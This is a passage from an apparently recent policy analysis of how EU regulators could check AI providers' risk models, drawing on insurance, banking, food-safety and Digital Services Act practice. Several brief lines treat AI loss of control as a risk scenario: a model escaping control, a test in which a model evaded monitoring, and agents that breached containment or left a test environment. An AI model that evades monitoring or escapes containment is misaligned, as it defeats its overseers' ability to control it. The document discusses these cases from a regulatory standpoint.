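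| Deaths per user a year | 4 in a billion | 2 in a billion | A product safety inspector |

The provider is responsible for what its AI model adds, whereas a hospital has to cope with every attack, whether or not the attackers used AI. The AI Office would therefore look mainly at the third column and a health ministry at the second. A risk model that reports only one of these columns is of little use to the authority that needs the other.

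Uncertainty also matters more for some decisions than for others. When the success rate of attacks varies from 1% to 5%, the yearly chance of at least one death varies from roughly 15% to 54%. The product rating stays low across this range, and a planner would probably prepare for the attacks at either end. But someone deciding whether to restrict the AI model would need a narrower range, because at the low end AI might prevent deaths.

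A provider can record how many attacks it expects, how many people each one harms, who those people are, what would happen without AI, and how uncertain each figure is. An authority can then calculate the measure it needs, so the provider doesn't have to choose one scale for everybody. An authority given only "4 in a billion per user" can't work out the underlying figures, because the deaths could come from one disaster or many small attacks.

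### Harms that do not fit one scale

Some harms can't be converted into deaths or euros without losing what makes them serious. Murray and colleagues measure cyber harm in US dollars and let the choice of unit depend on the type of risk. That works within one type, but an authority would have to put a price on a life to add the harm from cyberattacks to the harm from biological accidents, and a price on privacy violations to include those.

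Fundamental rights are particularly difficult because the draft standard's definition of harm includes interference with a right. According to a note in the standard, the interference need not cause any loss. A stranger who reads someone's medical records without consent interferes with that person's privacy, even if the person never finds out. Suppose the criminals in the hospital example also copy 50,000 patients' records in each successful attack. With AI, the number of people affected would rise from 1 million a year to 1.95 million, assuming no patient is affected twice. This harm would not appear in a count of deaths, and only a small part of it might appear as a financial loss.

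The number of people affected is also a poor measure of how serious the interference is, since a leaked psychiatric history may do more damage than a leaked appointment. The draft distinguishes absolute rights, which nobody may limit, from qualified rights, which the law allows others to limit under certain conditions. A provider can weigh a small interference with a qualified right against other interests, but it can't offset a violation of an absolute right, such as the ban on torture, by showing that its AI model saves hospitals money.

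Under the draft, severity does not have to be a number, so a provider could describe which right is harmed, who is affected, and whether the damage is reversible. The civil protection guidelines set a precedent for assessing such harms separately, because they use separate grids. The drawback is that separate scales leave the choice between a safeguard that prevents deaths and one that protects privacy to judgement.

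### When there is no probability to report

Defining risk by probability seems to conflict with the precautionary principle, which allows authorities to act before anyone can estimate the probability of harm. A provider can mostly avoid this conflict by marking an estimate as missing rather than treating the probability as zero. For example, there is no record of events such as an AI model escaping human control and causing €100 billion of damage. A provider that leaves this scenario out of its risk total has in effect given it a probability of zero.

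The provider can still calculate how likely the scenario would have to be to matter. It would add as much expected harm as the hospital attacks if its yearly probability were:

€156 million / €100 billion = 0.00156, or about 1 in 640

If the provider can't tell from the evidence whether the true figure is above or below 1 in 640, it has no basis for ranking the scenario below ransomware. It could report this comparison, what it knows about the scenario, and what it would need to find out. Precaution would then affect the decision, for instance by leading the provider to delay a release or add safeguards, while the estimate would still reflect the evidence.

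A weakness of this approach is that anyone can invent a catastrophe large enough to dominate the comparison. At €100 trillion of damage, a probability of 1 in 640,000 would be enough. The rule against conjecture in *Pfizer* does not bind providers, but it is a sensible filter. A scenario should have some evidence behind at least its main steps, such as a test in which an AI model evaded monitoring.

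### Merging assessments under the AI Act

The AI Act encourages providers of high-risk systems to fit their work into existing EU procedures. The main clauses are in *Article 8*, *Article 9* and *Article 17*, which the European Commission reproduces online.

Article 8(2) covers products, such as medical devices, that fall under both the AI Act and certain EU product laws. To ensure consistency and avoid duplication, it lets providers include the AI Act's tests, reports and documents in the procedures they already follow for the product. Article 9(10) lets providers combine the AI Act's risk management with any internal risk management process that another EU law already requires. Article 17(3) extends this to quality management, the written procedures a company uses to control design, testing and records.

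These clauses merge procedures without lowering the standard. A company that makes an AI tool for reading scans can keep one risk file for it, but must still assess the risk to patients' fundamental rights, even if the rules for medical devices cover only safety. Article 9(5) also requires both the remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk to be acceptable.

Under Article 17(4), a bank that develops its own credit-scoring system can meet most of the quality management duty by following financial law on internal governance. This partial exemption does not cover risk management, monitoring after release or the reporting of serious incidents, which shows where lawmakers thought existing rules were not enough. These limits make sense because a bank could control its own losses very well and still refuse people loans unfairly.

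The AI Omnibus may eventually let manufacturers skip some AI Act duties instead of merging them with others. Recital 5 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says the Commission should be able to limit particular duties where a product law already provides equivalent protection. The Commission would have to specify the products and duties concerned and ensure that the level of protection did not fall.

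The chapter on general-purpose AI models, Articles 51 to 56, has no equivalent of these clauses. Recital 118 addresses models inside very large platforms, but a recital can't create a right that the articles don't contain. A model provider may still reuse a test or a data protection assessment as evidence, but no rule entitles it to use one procedure for both laws, so it bears the risk that the AI Office will find the shared document inadequate.

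A company that builds a high-risk system on its own model might try to use Article 9(10) to merge its assessments under Articles 9 and 55. The clause refers to risk management under "other relevant provisions of Union law", which could in principle include Article 55, but it then mentions procedures under "that law", which suggests a separate law. The two assessments also differ in scope, because Article 9 concerns only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by providing technical information, and Article 55 has no such limit.

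One possible reason for the gap is that scanners and lifts already had risk files before anyone added AI to them, whereas general-purpose models had no existing procedure into which lawmakers could fit the new duty. Recital 81, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 81*, says future standards and Commission guidance should take account of how the Act and sectoral laws complement each other. The recital appears in the part on high-risk systems, but nothing prevents the AI Office from following the same approach for general-purpose models.

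### Standards that protect the organisation

International standards could connect these laws, since companies in many industries already use them. ISO 31000 covers risk management in any organisation, and ISO/IEC 23894 applies a similar process to AI. In both, an organisation establishes the context, identifies the risks, analyses them, compares them with criteria, and decides how to respond.

Risk management standards differ in whose risk they measure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* explains that ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on objectives. Product-safety standards follow ISO/IEC Guide 51, which, like the AI Act, defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm.

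In the hospital example, AI adds €76 million of harm a year. If the provider expects to pay compensation for 1% of that, its own expected loss is €760,000, which it can insure against. Insurance would deal with most of the risk from the provider's point of view, but it would not make the hospitals any safer. *Open Problems* therefore leaves out responses that do not reduce harm, such as transferring risk to an insurer.

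Organisational standards can protect the company without protecting the public, which is the objection to relying on them under the AI Act. A company could address this by making public safety one of its objectives under ISO 31000, but the standard would not oblige it to put safety before profit. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for European standards to support the Act. One of the resulting drafts, prEN 18228, explicitly excludes "managing risk faced by organizations" from its scope and instead covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

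The draft is still some way from having legal effect. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a catalogue entry for the draft, shows that it went out for comment on 7 May 2026, almost 15 months after that stage was due. Finland's standards body, SFS (2026), took comments until 9 July, and DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives a German comment period from 11 September to 11 November. The catalogue lists publication for 30 March 2027, about eight months before the first postponed duties on high-risk systems apply.

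The last steps toward publishing prEN 18228 may be quick. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets an AI standard skip the formal vote if the comment stage ends with a positive result. The committee would then deal with the comments in the next version, so the first edition could contain faults that reviewers had already pointed out. The shortcut may not apply in every case, since CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the entry for a related standard on quality management, records a formal approval vote that closed on 11 June 2026. After publication, prEN 18228 will give a presumption of conformity only once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal.

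Even then, the standard would not be enough for model providers, because it covers AI systems and its process starts from a system's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It also requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify an acceptable level, so two companies could fully comply and still accept different levels of risk. A model provider could use the standard's terms and risk file structure, but would have to set its own limit and consider risks beyond any single purpose.

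### How much of established risk management carries over?

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that AI companies should adopt the main elements of risk management used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They work at SaferAI, which developed the six-step method for estimating yearly harm. In their view, AI companies' safety policies departed from established practice without good reason. The policies set no well-defined limit on risk, included no systematic way to find risks, and did not quantify the risks they identified.

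The framework starts with a risk tolerance, a level of risk that the company commits not to exceed, preferably expressed as probability times severity per unit of time. The company then translates this tolerance into measures of how capable the AI model is and how well its safeguards work. For any given tolerance and level of capability, the safeguards must meet a certain standard.

Suppose the tolerance for the hospital example is €100 million a year. Harm is €80 million at the baseline and €156 million with an AI model that has no safeguards. If the safeguards have a probability p of holding completely, expected harm is:

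80 + (1 − p) × 76

This stays within €100 million only if p, the chance that the safeguards hold, is at least 74%. For a more capable AI model that would raise harm to €312 million, that chance would need to be at least 91%. If the tolerance were €70 million, no safeguard would be enough, because attacks without AI already cause more harm than that. A tolerance for an AI model should therefore usually apply to the harm the model adds.

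Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the risk tolerance through a democratic process. Their example is the US aviation regulator, which allows fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. For a hypothetical fleet of 10,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year, that means fewer than one catastrophic failure every 33 years. The limit works because everyone in aviation counts flight hours, but AI regulators have not agreed on an equivalent unit.

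Until regulators act, Campos and colleagues want companies to publish their own risk tolerance and justify any significant departure from the norms of other industries. It's unclear which norm a company should start from. One of their sample tolerances is a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. In the hospital example, AI adds 19 successful attacks a year, so the AI model would almost certainly exceed that limit if hospitals count as critical infrastructure. On the scale for consumer products, however, the same attacks rate as low.

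*Open Problems* gives several reasons to doubt that any existing technique transfers to frontier AI unchanged. Most AI risk management standards date from before general-purpose models and assume a system with a narrow task. Safety engineers normally begin by defining what a system is for and where its boundaries lie, but a general-purpose model's abilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. Methods for predicting misuse are immature, and most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically.

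The two positions are closer than they first appear. Papadatos is an author of both papers, although *Open Problems* notes that authorship does not imply agreement with every part. Campos and colleagues also change the methods they borrow, for example by adding open-ended testing in which people look for dangers the original risk model missed. A company might conclude that its AI model can't help with biological weapons because the model never learned the relevant facts in training. If the company then discovered that the model can work from long documents a user supplies, it would have to revise its risk model to include this route.

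Much of established risk management practice should carry over to AI. A company can set a limit before testing, record its assumptions and name the person responsible for a risk without any accident statistics. Estimating the probability of failure is harder. Engineers can test thousands of valves and use the failure rate to predict how likely the next one is to fail in similar conditions. But if an AI provider's tests suggest a 74% chance that its safeguards will hold, that figure is based on the attacks its testers knew about. Criminals can look for new attacks and share the ones that work, so the figure may be out of date within weeks.

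## Who should check a risk model, and by what standard?

EU insurance law already contains detailed tests for a company's own risk model. Under the Solvency II Directive, an insurer must hold enough capital to survive a very bad year. It can calculate the amount with a standard formula or with an "internal model", its own model of storms, market crashes and other sources of loss. Holding capital is expensive, so the insurer benefits if its model produces a low risk estimate. An AI provider has a similar incentive, because a low estimate makes a release easier to justify.

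The insurer therefore needs permission, because Article 112 covers only models that supervisors have approved. The article appears in *General provisions for the approval of full and partial internal models*, part of the online rulebook of EIOPA, the EU insurance authority. The insurer must submit evidence that its model passes the tests in Articles 120 to 125, and the supervisor has six months to decide on a complete application.

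### What an insurer has to prove

Article 120, in EIOPA's *Use test*, requires an insurer to show that its model plays an important role in how it manages risk and makes decisions. A company that ignores its model when setting prices has little reason to keep the model accurate.

Much like the Code of Practice, Article 121 prescribes no particular method. But under EIOPA's *Statistical quality standards*, the insurer must use current, credible information and be able to justify its assumptions to the supervisor. It must update its data at least once a year and cover all material risks. It may assume that some risks offset each other only if the supervisor is satisfied with how it measures the offset. It may count protection such as reinsurance, but must allow for the chance that the reinsurer fails to pay.

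Article 101 sets the required level of safety. *The Calibration Standards* explains that the insurer's capital must cover its losses over one year with 99.5% confidence, which means surviving any loss up to the size it expects to exceed only once in 200 years. If the insurer simulates 10,000 possible years, it needs enough capital to cover its losses in all but the worst 50. Article 122, in EIOPA's *Calibration standards*, lets the insurer model a different period or measure if policyholders are equally well protected.

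Article 123, on profit and loss attribution, requires an insurer to examine at least once a year where its profits and losses came from and to show how the risk categories in its model explain them. Suppose a home insurer loses €30 million, €20 million of it to hail, and its model covers only floods and windstorms. Even if the total is close to the forecast, the model leaves out the main cause.

Under Article 124, validation is a regular cycle of checks. EIOPA's *Validation standards* include comparing the model's results with experience, testing how much those results change when key assumptions change, and assessing the quality of the data. More detailed rules, also in the EIOPA rulebook, require the people who validate the model to be independent of those who build and run it.

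Article 125 requires the insurer to document the model's theory, assumptions and mathematics, and the circumstances in which it does not work well. Under Article 126, an insurer that buys a model or data from another company must still pass the tests. The committee of supervisors that preceded EIOPA wrote 206 pages of advice on all these provisions (CEIOPS, 2009), while the Code of Practice covers risk modelling in a few lines.

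Under Article 118, *Non-compliance of the internal model*, an insurer whose approved model stops meeting the tests must promptly either give the supervisor a plan to fix it or show that the effect is immaterial. If the insurer doesn't carry out the plan, the supervisor can make it return to the standard formula. The AI Office can reject a provider's reasoning, but it has no official risk model to put in its place.

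### What banks do about machine learning

Banks also use internal models to calculate capital, mainly by estimating how many borrowers will default. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, publishes a guide to what it expects of these models. The ECB (2025) revised the guide in July 2025 and clarified that banks should be able to explain machine learning models, and that these models should perform well enough to justify their complexity. The current edition (ECB, 2026) keeps the machine learning section.

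*Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions, describes the checks in more detail. Validators should test the model on borrowers and periods outside its training data. They should also check whether random choices in training change the results, and the bank should record those choices so that others can reproduce the model. Banks that use a second model to explain the first should assess the second at least once a year.

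AI providers that use a language model to simulate expert opinion could check its estimates by repeating the same questions with different wording and random settings. If the estimated chance of breaking into a hospital's network ranged from 15% to 40%, the provider would know not to rely on a single answer of 25%.

The ECB has also changed when it checks models. Banks used to have to wait for its review before using a materially changed credit-risk model. Since 1 October 2026, they can usually start using one soon after submitting a complete application, if their own control function credibly confirms that the new model meets the rules. The ECB (2026) limits any resulting fall in capital requirements until its inspectors have examined the model. Suppose a bank has €1 billion of loans with a risk weight of 50%, so it calculates its required capital on €500 million. Its new model lowers the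 weight to 40%, but the ECB's floor is 98% of the current weight, or 49%. Until the inspection, the bank must therefore calculate its required capital on €490 million, not €400 million.

The AI Office could borrow this idea. If a provider revised its risk model and the hospital estimate fell from €156 million to €60 million, the provider could release its AI model without waiting, but would have to keep safeguards designed for nearly the old figure until an independent reviewer had checked the revision. But the ECB reached this point slowly. It reviewed banks' models across the board between 2016 and 2021 and carried out 74 on-site investigations in 2025 alone, while AI providers' control functions have no comparable record.

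### Which tests carry over to AI?

| Test | Version for an AI provider | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Show a decision that the estimate influenced | Yes |
| Statistical quality | Justify assumptions and cover all material risks | Partly, because nobody has a complete list of risks |
| Calibration | Estimate the harm in a 1-in-200 year | The provider can calculate it, but nobody can confirm it |
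| Profit and loss attribution | Match each incident to a scenario in the risk model | Yes, with incidents in place of profits and losses |
| Validation | Vary key assumptions and compare results with experience | The first half does; the second lacks data |
| Documentation | Record methods, assumptions and known weaknesses | Yes |

The use test would show how much weight a provider gives its estimate, which the Code does not specify. An examiner could ask what the provider would have done if the hospital estimate had been €312 million instead of €156 million. If it would have done the same, the estimate had little influence on the release.

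Attribution would be useful because AI incidents have already happened, even if there is no long record of losses. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, for example, the AI Office could ask OpenAI whether its risk model covered agents leaving a test environment. If it didn't, OpenAI had missed a scenario. If it did but put the probability close to zero, OpenAI would need to explain that estimate.

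A 1-in-200-year figure would also account for rare disasters that barely change the average. In the hospital example, criminals succeed 39 times in an average year with AI. If the attacks are independent, a 1-in-200 year would have about 56 successful attacks and €224 million of harm. If there were also a 1% chance each year (an invented figure) that a single software flaw let criminals into 300 more hospitals, average harm would rise only from €156 million to €168 million, but harm in a 1-in-200 year would rise to about €1.36 billion.

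That figure is hard to check. Even insurers learn little about extreme losses from ten years without one. If the true yearly chance of such a loss were 5% instead of 0.5%, ten years would still pass without one about 60% of the time. But insurers can at least compare the rest of their forecast with decades of ordinary claims, whereas the catastrophes in AI risk models have no loss history.

### Expert judgement with sparse data

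Food assessors have more experience working without enough data. EFSA, the EU's food safety authority, published guidance on eliciting expert knowledge in 2014 and on analysing uncertainty in 2018. EFSA collects expert opinions as carefully as it collects measurements.

Assessors start by defining a quantity that nobody knows yet but that somebody could in principle observe. For example, they might ask how many of the next 100 EU hospitals whose records criminals encrypt will fail to restore them within seven days. That is better than asking whether hospital backups are reliable, which is too vague to have a definite answer.

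The 2014 guidance describes several ways to combine experts' answers. In the Sheffield method, experts discuss the question and agree on a range that a rational, impartial observer might accept. In a Delphi process, they answer separately over several rounds, which makes it harder for a senior colleague to dominate. Cooke's method adds test questions whose answers the organisers can check. Suppose an expert gives ten ranges, each meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true value, and only four do. That expert is badly overconfident, so their answers get less weight. A provider could put such questions to simulated experts too, though the answers may have been in the language model's training data.

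EFSA's scientists list the sources of uncertainty in an assessment and, where they can, estimate their combined effect on the conclusion. EFSA also defines words by probability ranges, so "likely" means a probability of 66–90% and "unlikely" means 10–33%. If the scientists can't give any probability, they report that the assessment is inconclusive.

An AI provider could adopt all of this now and replace scores such as "moderate" with terms such as "unlikely (10–33%)". The methods can show how sure experts are and whether they tend to be too sure. But an expert who judges past ransomware attacks well may still be wrong about attacks that use next year's AI models.

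### Who checks AI providers now?

Under the Code, the first checks take place inside the company. Commitment 8 requires a signatory to allocate four responsibilities, which the European Commission's report of October 2026 lists as risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. In the hospital example, a board committee might oversee the risk, and a head of product might own it, meaning she has to manage it. A risk officer would support and monitor her work, and an internal auditor would tell the board whether the process was adequate.

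These people also need staff, money, information and computing power. Without computing power, an auditor who doubts a test result can't rerun the test. The signatory must describe the allocation in its Safety and Security Framework and promote a culture in which staff take a balanced approach to risk. The report concentrates on the division of responsibilities, which it describes as the area most in need of clarification.

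The Code also normally requires signatories to use independent external evaluators, with two exemptions. One covers models that are at least as safe as a suitable reference model. The other applies if the provider can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. The provider must then account for the additional uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exemption is realistic while evaluators are scarce, but providers could use it to avoid external evaluation by offering unattractive terms.

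On 15 July 2026, the AI Office presented a proposal on who counts as a qualified and independent evaluator to experts from 19 organisations. It is developing a system to score evaluators on both points, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October. Evaluators should know the field of risk, be skilled at testing, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence. Participants responded positively but raised concerns and asked for clearer criteria on financial and management independence. The AI Office describes the result as its current view, which may change.

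Financial independence is hard to achieve because the provider usually hires the evaluator. An evaluator that earns 60% of its income from one provider may hesitate to publish a damaging result, even if nobody asks it to hold back. A score can reveal this dependence but not remove it. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the July workshop also makes clear that the proposed criteria don't apply to experts the Commission appoints for its own evaluations.

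The AI Office is now considering "embedded evaluations", in which outside evaluators work with a provider over an extended period and have much the same access as an employee to its internal models, systems, staff and documents. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026 announces a workshop on the subject for January 2027. Open questions include whether evaluators should see training data, incident records and AI models that the provider uses only internally, and when the provider may delay or redact their findings. One suggestion is that a redacted report should indicate whether the missing material affects its conclusions.

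Embedded evaluators could see the spreadsheet behind an estimate and ask the person who built it why it uses a 40% failure rate for backups. Evaluators who only send prompts to an AI model cannot do this. But people who work beside a provider's staff for a year may come to share their assumptions. The workshop may therefore discuss rotating individual evaluators and imposing cooling-off periods.

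On the public side, the Scientific Panel advises the AI Office and supports enforcement under rules that the European Commission (2025) adopted. The Commission appointed the panel's members in a personal capacity in June 2026, and they can also alert the Office to systemic risks. After a special meeting on 9 October, according to the Commission, the panel contributed to the questions that the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic about their models breaching containment. The panel is now planning work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and socio-technical risks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Risk modelling could come up in any of these areas, but the Commission does not list it as a separate one.

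### A correct test inside a faulty risk model

Most of these outside checks concern what an AI model can do, which is only one input to a risk model. Suppose an evaluator confirms that an AI model broke into a well-defended practice network in 8 of 20 attempts. The provider concludes from this that criminals would get into 25% of hospital networks instead of 20%, and combines that figure with estimates about criminals and hospitals, including the 40% chance that backups fail. If backups actually fail 60% of the time, expected harm is €234 million a year instead of €156 million, even though the evaluator's report is correct.

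An expert in testing could find that mistake only if they also knew how hospitals store their records. Published guidance, however, is mostly about tests. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* covers benchmarks and human uplift studies, from design to documentation. The UK AI Security Institute's guidance for third-party evaluators explains how to choose benchmarks and produce comparable results.

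Neither the AI Act nor the Code expressly requires an independent outsider to check a provider's risk model. The Act's evaluation duty and the Code's provisions on external evaluators both concern tests of the AI model. The AI Office's call for the July workshop referred to evaluators who also "assess their systemic risks", which could include reviewing a risk model, but the call does not oblige providers to have one reviewed.

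The closest requirement is risk assurance under Commitment 8. Someone must assure the board, or another suitable independent body, that the company's risk assessment and mitigation are adequate. An auditor could hardly do this properly without looking at the risk modelling. But the Code requires outside assurance only "as appropriate" and doesn't specify tests like those in Solvency II. A signatory must also conduct its own review of its Framework at least once a year.

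The AI Office receives the risk modelling results in the Model Report and can request more information under Article 91. It can therefore check a risk model, but it doesn't have to approve one before the AI model is released. Its evaluation power under Article 92 is directed at the AI model, although it can use that power to investigate systemic risks. An insurer must prove that its risk model works before benefiting from it, but an AI provider may never have to defend its risk model to anyone outside the company.

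### Who should build the model, and who should challenge it?

Some experts at the risk-modelling workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper wanted providers to produce at least a baseline risk model, which external evaluators could then check, challenge or extend with their own information. The provider knows its safeguards best and can see how people use its products. Making the provider build the risk model also puts the cost on the company that profits from the release.

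The provider's interest in the result is a good reason to have an outsider challenge its risk model. At a workshop organised by Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, Rumman Chowdhury of the organisation Humane Intelligence criticised how "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) argues that third-party assessment is indispensable because it brings independence, a wider range of methods and public credibility. These are good reasons too, but none of this shows that the outsider should build the first version. An outsider who starts from nothing may need months to learn what the provider already knows.

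A challenger could also build a second risk model. Jackson and colleagues see an advantage in having several, because agreement between models with different assumptions increases confidence, while disagreement shows which assumptions matter. If a challenger estimated €234 million for the hospitals and the provider €156 million, they could trace the gap to their assumptions about the backups and look for better data. Weather forecasters average their models, giving more weight to those that have predicted well. AI risk models have no such track record, so any weights would be little more than opinion, and it would be safer to publish the disagreement.

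Workshop participants agreed that the same organisation should not sell services to a developer and later audit it. This is difficult in a small field, because the group that designed a modelling method may be the best qualified to help a provider use it, and for that reason a poor choice to check the result. The paper suggests research into random assignment of evaluators, so that providers couldn't pick a lenient one. The scheme would need enough qualified evaluators for a public authority to choose from, and funding to pay them.

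Challengers also need information that may be dangerous to publish. Workshop participants supported tiered disclosure, in which different readers see different amounts of detail. For the hospital risk model, the public might learn that recovery time drives much of the harm. The AI Office would see the probabilities, and a small group of trusted specialists would see which safeguard fails and how. Participants also thought the structure of a risk model was often more useful to share than its exact figures. That is true for people planning defences, but checkers also need the figures, because a model with a sound structure can still contain bad estimates.

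Legal liability can also discourage disclosure, because a provider that reports an unsolved problem creates evidence that it knew about the danger. Workshop participants therefore suggested "safe harbour" rules to protect people who report in good faith. This protection should be narrow. For example, it could cover reporting a flaw in hospital safeguards without excusing a provider that then left the flaw unfixed for a year. Participants also proposed an independent reporting channel, modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, for companies that hesitate to report directly to regulators.

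Checks also have to continue after release. Jackson and colleagues recommend recording each assumption, the evidence behind it and how confident the modellers are. A new kind of attack or a much more capable AI model would then trigger a review of the assumptions it affects. They warn against relying on fixed dates alone. Reviews triggered by events can pick up sudden changes, but scheduled reviews are still useful for finding slow changes that nobody noticed. Under Solvency II rules in the EIOPA rulebook, an insurer that relies on certain approximations must show once a year, and whenever its risk profile changes significantly, that policyholders are protected. The Code's rules for updating Model Reports also combine fixed dates with event triggers.

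The most ambitious proposal is a body that would compare independently built risk models and publish an overall view, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate research. Participants liked the idea but pointed out that governments have pressed the climate panel to be cautious in its estimates. An AI equivalent would face pressure from developers as well as governments. A small expert body could work faster and might resist some of that pressure, but it would have more trouble winning public trust or getting the information it needs. The paper suggests that simpler, repeatable risk models and clear procedures would probably be better for deciding whether an AI model has crossed a risk threshold than an elaborate risk model that only its builders can run.

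## Where do model duties overlap with platform, data protection and rights assessments?

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), an independent auditor must examine the risk assessments of the largest online platforms and search engines every year. The AI Act has no such rule for model providers. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, including the audit, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI will then have to assess ChatGPT under the DSA and the model behind it under the AI Act.

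### One chatbot, seven assessments

The table lists the risk assessments that a chatbot could need if it has 60 million users in the EU and its developer also trained the model. It leaves out assessments under cybersecurity law.

| Assessment | When it applies | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic risks of the model (AI Act, Article 55) | The model has systemic risk | AI Office |
| Systemic risks of the service, yearly (DSA, Article 34) | The Commission has designated the service | The Commission and a national authority, later the public |
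| Systemic risks of a major new feature (DSA, Article 34) | Before launch, if the feature could critically affect the risks | The Commission and a national authority |
| Balancing test for personal data (GDPR, Article 6) | The company relies on its "legitimate interests" to use the data | Nobody automatically, but the company must be able to justify the result |
| Data protection impact assessment (GDPR, Article 35) | The data processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk | Nobody automatically; the data protection authority if the company can't reduce a high risk |
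| Risk management for a high-risk system (AI Act, Article 9) | Someone turns the chatbot into, say, a tool for screening job applicants | National authorities on request, and in some cases an outside certification body |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (AI Act, Article 27) | A public body, or certain other users such as banks, puts a high-risk system to use | National market surveillance authority |

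The developer may have to carry out the first five itself. Once the duties on high-risk systems apply, they will often fall on the developer's customers, who will need information from the developer.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 34 of the DSA covers risks that stem from the design, functioning or use of a service and its "related systems", including algorithms. The company must consider how severe and probable each risk is, as under the AI Act. Replacing the model in a chatbot with a much more capable one could count as a major new feature. A single release might therefore require both a Model Report and a new DSA assessment.

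Under Article 35, the company must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds. It might change how the chatbot chooses its sources, for example, or label its images as artificial. It must also consider how these measures affect fundamental rights, since a filter that blocks every question about suicide could keep people from finding help.

Article 37 requires the yearly audit, at the company's expense. The auditor must not have sold the company other services on the same matters in the previous 12 months, and cannot charge a fee that depends on the result. If the audit opinion isn't fully positive, the company has a month to explain how it will follow the recommendations or why it won't. Article 42 requires the company to send its risk assessment, mitigation measures and audit report to the authorities, and to publish them within three months of receiving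 the audit. It may remove confidential information from the public version.

The first designated platforms had to comply from August 2023 and published their reports in late 2024. On the same timetable, OpenAI would publish its first report on ChatGPT around spring 2028, by which time it will probably have replaced the model the report describes.

It's also unclear how much of ChatGPT the assessment must cover. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that can search "in principle, all websites" and return results "in any format", as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that meets this definition because it can search the web. OpenAI reported 159.1 million monthly EU users for the search function alone, but people also use ChatGPT without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and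 the EU*, suggest that the chat function could count as a related system. *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*, in Business Standard, reports that the Commission expects to be able to examine the functions behind ChatGPT and related systems "where applicable", which doesn't settle whether the assessment must cover chat.

A chatbot can also come under these rules as part of another service. Before the designation, Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* cited a Commission source as saying that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been built into a social network, as Grok is. A chatbot that neither searches the web nor belongs to a designated service may therefore fall outside the DSA's strictest rules, however many people use it.

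### Grok and the 2026 platform reports

Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, is the first big test of how these duties apply to generative AI. From 31 December 2025, users asked it to undress real people in photographs, and X did not restrict the feature until 8 January. Grok published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, according to estimates in The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*.

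The Commission opened its investigation on 26 January 2026. It is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of Grok, and whether X sent it a specific risk assessment before launching the features, according to The Brussels Times's *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images*. The Commission also extended an older case to cover X's move to a Grok-based system for recommending posts. In September 2025, it had already asked X about antisemitic content from Grok, according to SigmaLive's *Έρευνα στα συστήματα συστάσεων Grok και X βάσει του DSA*.

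The case was still undecided in early December 2026. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X had not assessed Grok as a risk in any of its three annual reports. In one report, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system, depending on the version. If platforms can choose what counts as a related system, they can leave their riskiest features out of their assessments.

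Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found a little more in X's latest report, which acknowledges that AI features can make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce but mostly treats such images as content that people make elsewhere and bring to X. This is compatible with Vergnolle's finding, since a report can discuss AI-generated images without assessing the company's own image generator.

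All 12 services in Scott and Jahangir's comparison discuss generative AI. Google added the risks of people using AI when thinking about suicide and of unhealthy relationships with chatbots. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but it was unclear whether this covered all AI-generated videos on the platform, so the figure doesn't measure how well the labelling works.

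The audits omit some of the areas where they would be most useful. Many auditors declined to judge areas that regulators were already investigating, because they could not see all the evidence. KPMG did not assess how TikTok protects minors, and Deloitte excluded seven risks at the online marketplace Shein. An auditor who took the same approach to X would leave out Grok. Elsewhere, the audits exposed weak assessments. AliExpress rated the risk of fraud on its marketplace as "very low", but its auditor, FTI Consulting, found that it had not shown that its safeguards against illegal and counterfeit goods were effective enough.

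### Which harms each law covers

The Code and the DSA use many of the same terms, such as "public security" and "fundamental rights", but the Code applies a narrower test. Apart from its four mandatory risks, the Code covers only risks specific to the most capable models.

| Harm | Digital Services Act | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal content, such as sales of counterfeit goods | Yes | Only if specific to the most capable models |
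| Loss of media pluralism, harm to consumers | Yes | Only if specific to the most capable models |
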